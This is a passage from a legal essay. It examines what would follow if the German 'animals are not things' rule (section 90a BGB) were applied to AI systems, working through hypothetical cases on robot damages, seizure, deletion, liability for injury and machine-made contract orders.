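Sylwia Wojtczak objects to basing AI's legal status on that of animals or companies in a 2022 article in *AI & Society*, which Mocanu quotes. She argues that the analogy suggests "a single hierarchy or sequence of entities", ranked by their resemblance to human beings, with rights allotted by rank. A fluent chatbot might then rank above a horse, although the horse can feel pain and there is no good evidence that the chatbot can. A trading program would rank low because it does not resemble a person, although it may conclude thousands of contracts a day.

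The objection is strong against the argument that robots deserve the same legal status as animals because they are at least as clever. It does not apply directly to the wording of section 90a, which contains no test of intelligence. But a legislature that used the wording for AI would still need a reason, and the original reason, the capacity to suffer, is also a similarity to humans.

Forster and Rieder count animals among the legal objects of the BGB, alongside things and rights. Robots are things under current law, and if they were removed from that category as animals were, they would still be legal objects.

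Forster and Rieder use animals once to argue in favour of robots. Some constitutional lawyers infer from the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law that only human beings can be legal subjects. Forster and Rieder answer that the constitution already allows exceptions to its focus on humans. The Federal Constitutional Court grants basic rights to foundations, which consist of assets and have no members, and Article 20a protects animals. They conclude that recognising robots as legal subjects would not in itself be unconstitutional.

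This is the closest that German animal law comes to supporting a status for AI in any of these works, and the support is from the constitution, not section 90a. Article 20a shows that the constitution can protect non-humans, but the support is limited because, on one of the readings that Forster and Rieder report, the article gives animals no rights of their own.

Even so, Forster and Rieder want to keep the line between human and machine. They recall that the ancient Greeks put animals and even objects on trial. On Thasos, the family of a man killed by a falling pillar took the pillar to court. They argue that the Romans had already moved away from such ideas, and that giving too much weight to the autonomy of things would mean returning to them. Earlier in the article, however, they call a special electronic person with rights tailored to its tasks a sensible solution, because the existing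 categories could then stay as they are. They find nothing in the constitution that forbids creating one, so their final preference rests on the ideal of the human being that underlies the legal system.

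## What would follow if the same words were applied to AI

Van den Hoven van Genderen asked whether a rule like the Dutch one should cover certain social robots, but he did not work out what would happen if it did. A made-up clause on the German pattern makes that possible. It is only an illustration, and nobody has proposed it:

> AI systems are not things. Special statutes protect them. The rules on things apply to them correspondingly, unless the law provides otherwise.

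Applying this clause to invented cases can show what would change in German law if courts read it literally. It cannot predict how judges would rule, because they can be inventive, as the one in Bad Mergentheim was about the divorced couple's dog. It also cannot show whether the words would change how people treat machines, the kind of effect the coalition hoped for with animals in 1990.

The clause needs to define AI, whereas section 90a could leave "animal" undefined because people rarely disagree about whether something is an animal. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers a care robot, but also a program that ranks loan applications.

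### Robots, software and section 90

A care robot is a thing under section 90 BGB because it has a body, and the first sentence of section 90a, if applied to AI, would take it out of that category. A chatbot on a distant server probably isn't a thing under section 90 to begin with, because it has no body of its own.

In 2006, however, the BGH treated standard software as a thing under rental law, because a program is always stored on a physical medium, even if the customer only uses it over the internet. Under the first sentence of the clause, such software would no longer be a thing, but under the third, the rules for things would still apply to it.

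Unlike a dog, a robot may be steered by a program that runs in a data centre and steers thousands of other robots. If "AI system" means the program, the robot's arms and wheels remain things, and the clause does not cover most of what the owner bought. If it means the whole machine, someone has to decide how much of the data centre counts as part of it.

German lawmakers have mostly avoided deciding what software is. Section 453 BGB applies the rules on the sale of things correspondingly to rights and "other objects", so a court can apply them to the sale of a program without classifying the program as a thing. Since 2022, sections 327 and following have given consumers a right to working digital products and to updates, whether the program is downloaded or supplied on a disc.

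The new Product Liability Act does something similar. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the federal government's draft of the Act, lists software, whether on a device or in the cloud, as a product alongside movable things and electricity. Forster and Rieder report that commentators disagreed about whether software alone was a product under the previous Act of 1989. The draft settles the dispute by widening the definition of "product", without giving software a new status.

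### A statute to refer to

The Animal Protection Act had existed since 1972 when the second sentence of section 90a came into force. No comparable law exists for AI systems. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights against harm from AI systems. Its German implementing law has applied since 29 July 2026 and covers the responsible authorities, support for innovation and fines, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Copyright and the criminal offence of altering someone else's data protect software, but for the benefit of whoever holds the rights in it.

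The second sentence of the clause would therefore be untrue when it took effect. A legislature could instead write "Special statutes govern them", which would be accurate but would no longer express any concern for AI systems.

The other option is to pass a protective statute first, and its drafters would have to decide what counts as harm to an AI system. The Animal Protection Act forbids people to inflict pain, suffering or harm on an animal without reasonable cause. A vet can testify about pain in a dog, but no expert can yet testify with similar authority about a language model.

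### Back to the rules on things

For a robot, the third sentence would work as it does for a dog, and the buyer would own the robot much as before.

The effect on pure software is stranger, because the clause would make it more like a thing than it is now. Ownership under section 903 BGB exists only in things, so today a developer holds copyright in a program and a customer has a licence to use it. Read literally, the third sentence would apply the rules on ownership to the program as if it were a physical object, even though the first sentence would state that AI systems are not things.

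The practical change might be small, because copyright law "provides otherwise" on many points and courts would ask whether each rule's purpose fits AI. But the clause would give lawyers a new argument in some disputes. For example, if an intruder wipes a customer's AI agent from a rented server, it is unclear whether he has damaged the customer's property. Under the clause, the customer could argue that he has.

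### Repair, seizure and deletion

Suppose an elderly woman owns a care robot worth €2,000. A delivery man carelessly pushes it down the stairs, and the repair would cost €6,000. Under section 251(2) BGB he can pay her the robot's value instead. For cars, the BGH allows repair costs up to 30 per cent above the value if the owner actually has the car repaired. Even if a court extended that rule to robots, the limit here would be €2,600.

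The clause would not change this result. The robot would no longer be a thing, but the third sentence would apply section 251(2) to it correspondingly, so she would again get €2,000. The sentence in section 251(2) that allows higher compensation covers only the treatment of injured animals. She would recover more only if the legislature added a similar sentence for AI systems.

German law can require someone who injures an animal to pay for treatment that costs much more than the animal is worth. It is hard to see why the same rule should apply to a damaged robot. An injured dog is in pain, and a new dog is not the same dog. A new robot would not at first know its owner's routines, but in many cases the manufacturer can copy the old robot's stored data to it. The person who damaged the robot could then reasonably ask why he should pay three times the price of an equivalent robot to have it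 repaired.

Suppose the woman falls into debt and a bailiff comes to the flat. Section 811 of the Code of Civil Procedure exempts things that a debtor needs for health reasons, so the bailiff cannot seize the robot if she depends on it to get out of bed, but he can if she keeps it only for company. The clause would change neither result, because the separate exemption for pets, which would protect a dog she keeps for company, applies only to animals.

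A special rule could exempt companion robots from seizure too, and there might be a case for one, since losing a companion could hurt the debtor badly. That reason concerns the debtor's welfare, so a legislature could act on it while the robot remained a thing.

Suppose a robot's owner resets it to its factory state, erasing three years of what it has learned. Section 903 of the Civil Code lets her do so today. If the "animals are not things" rule were extended to AI, section 903 would still apply to the robot, with any necessary modifications, and she could still reset it. A dog's owner is more restricted, because the Animal Protection Act makes it a crime to kill a vertebrate without reasonable cause. The result for the robot would change only if there were a comparable ban on deletion.

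Such a ban would be difficult to write. The dog's death is final, but the manufacturer may hold a copy of the robot's memory, and the underlying model may run in every other robot of the series. The drafters would have to choose whether to protect the memory, the individual copy or the model. If they chose the model, the ban would mainly bind the manufacturer, because the owner usually cannot delete it.

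### An injured bystander

If the robot turns abruptly and a visiting neighbour falls over it and breaks her wrist, she can claim damages from the owner under section 823(1) BGB only if the owner was at fault, for instance by ignoring a warning to have the brakes checked. Forster and Rieder point out that fault is hard to establish when the user of an autonomous robot cannot influence or control what it does.

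If a pet dog had tripped the neighbour, she would have had a much easier claim. Under section 833 BGB, anyone who keeps an animal must pay when it kills or injures a person or damages a thing, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The section makes an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood. A shepherd whose working dog bites a walker is not liable if he supervised the dog with proper care, or if the bite would have happened even with such care.

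The illustrative clause would not extend keeper liability under section 833 to AI systems, because the clause's third sentence refers to the rules on things, and section 833 is a rule on animals. Courts explain keeper liability by the unpredictability of animals, which suggests a comparison with robots, but this liability does not depend on section 90a. It has been in the code since 1900, when animals were still things, and the 1990 reform did not change how it worked.

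The neighbour also could not expect a court to extend section 833 to robots by analogy. German tort law generally makes people pay only for harm they caused through fault. The Reichsgericht (the highest civil court until 1945) and later the BGH treated strict liability as an exception and refused to extend it to cases the legislature had not named. Most of the commentators whom Forster and Rieder cite agree, though Johannes Hager would allow analogies to individual provisions.

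Herbert Zech, a specialist in technology law, also thinks that courts could apply section 833 to AI by analogy under existing law. But according to Forster and Rieder, he rejects the result because of the exception for working animals and because private users cannot control AI well enough. If the exception carried over, a nursing home that used the robot in its business could avoid liability by showing that it had been careful, while the elderly woman, who understands the robot far less, would have to pay however careful she had been.

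A legislature could still expressly make keepers liable for their robots. Among scholars, Peter Bräutigam and Thomas Klindt support a rule modelled on section 833, while Georg Borges and Malte Grützmacher oppose one. New strict liability usually comes from a statute on a specific risk. For example, a government bill on which the Bundestag was due to vote on 9 July 2026 would make keepers of e-scooters liable so that accident victims can claim more easily (Hausding 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*). The bill does not require the law to stop treating e-scooters as things.

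### The manufacturer's liability

The neighbour may do better against the manufacturer, who is liable for defective products even when not at fault. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it in national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the new Product Liability Act in October 2026 and that it applies from 9 December. Under the government's draft, the Act of 1989 continues to govern products that came onto the market by 8 December, so courts will have to work with both Acts for years.

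Under the draft, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer who can still send updates can be liable for defects that a later update causes and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The neighbour will rarely know why the robot turned. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if she proves that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused her injury. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is probable.

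The German federal government gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. If the carmaker agreed to the connection with the service, the carmaker and the service provider are both liable, in addition to the car's keeper and driver, who are liable under road traffic law. The motor insurer can pay the victim first and then recover money from the two companies.

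Some harm is still not covered. The neighbour gets nothing from the manufacturer if the robot was not defective, or if the science and technology of the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. The Act protects only natural persons, and only against injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. Still, the responsibility gap is narrower than it was in 2017, when the European Parliament raised the idea of an electronic person.

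The clause would not change this. A robot that was no longer a thing would still count as a movable thing by analogy, and its software is a product in its own right. Germany could not use the clause to take robots out of the Act, because the directive in principle does not let member states depart from its level of protection.

### An order nobody expected

In the last case, the woman lets the robot buy household goods. When she complains of back pain, it orders a €900 mattress. She had not foreseen the order and does not want the mattress.

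The BGB has no concept of a declaration made by a machine. Forster and Rieder consider ways to attribute a robot's declaration to its user. The robot is not a messenger, because it produces the declaration itself, whereas a messenger delivers someone else's. If it is a representative, the limits of its authority are difficult to determine because it decides for itself what to do. If it exceeds them, section 179 BGB makes the representative liable, but the robot has no money to pay with.

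That leaves the general rules on declarations, under which the order would probably bind the woman because she set the robot up to buy things for her. This is less certain if the robot is very autonomous. She may not need to dispute the order, since consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. A business whose AI purchasing agent ordered the wrong steel would not have this right.

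The clause would not help either side, because the rules on things determine who owns the robot and what others may do to it, but not who is bound by the orders it places. Section 90a offers no precedent on that question, since animals do not conclude contracts.

A special rule could state that an AI system's declarations bind whoever deploys it. The legislature could also give the system partial legal capacity, but it could not let the system make contracts without also making it a legal subject. As Forster and Rieder explain, the BGB presupposes that whoever concludes a contract can hold rights and duties, whereas Roman law could separate the ability to contract from the ability to hold rights and duties.

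Christiane Wendehorst has suggested setting up a company for the robot, backed by a liability fund. Forster and Rieder consider this an artificial detour that would add problems of company law. But the seller of the mattress could sue the company under existing law, and no court would have to decide what kind of entity the robot is.

### Protecting a system and answering for it

These cases call for two kinds of rule. A rule against deleting the robot would protect it from people, which makes sense only if the robot has interests of its own or people have a strong reason to act as though it did. A rule on the neighbour's injury or the mattress would decide who is responsible for what the robot does, and it requires someone who can pay. One kind of rule can be needed without the other, since a hen needs protection although it never orders anything, and a purchasing program needs a rule on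 who pays even if nothing can hurt it.

Section 90a is about protection, and its wording does nothing about the responsibility gaps that most proposals for a legal status for AI aim to close. Making the machine itself liable would raise the same funding question as the digital *peculium*. Forster and Rieder describe two possible sources of money, compulsory insurance or a fund that producers and operators pay into. They also report Martin Ebers's objections that it may be impossible to locate the AI system responsible, even with a register of machines, and that a fund can become insolvent.

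Someone who takes AI welfare seriously could reply that this misses the clause's purpose, which is to set AI systems apart from ordinary property in case they one day prove able to suffer. If they did, parliament could add protective rules without first having to argue about whether machines are persons. Section 90a worked somewhat like this in 1990, when it gave the legislature a heading for new rules on animals.

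The reply has some force, because parliaments are slow and manufacturers would by then have a great deal to lose. But the Animal Protection Act protected animals for 18 years while they were still legally things, so a legislature that found evidence of suffering in AI systems could forbid cruelty to them without first changing their legal status. Until such evidence is found, the placeholder would also cover programs that rank loan applications, and it might suggest to users that their chatbot has feelings.

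A narrower version would avoid some of these problems by applying only to systems that parliament names in a statute, once there is good evidence that they can suffer. It would have no effect until then, and parliament would still have to decide whether resetting such a system, copying it or leaving it switched off harms it.
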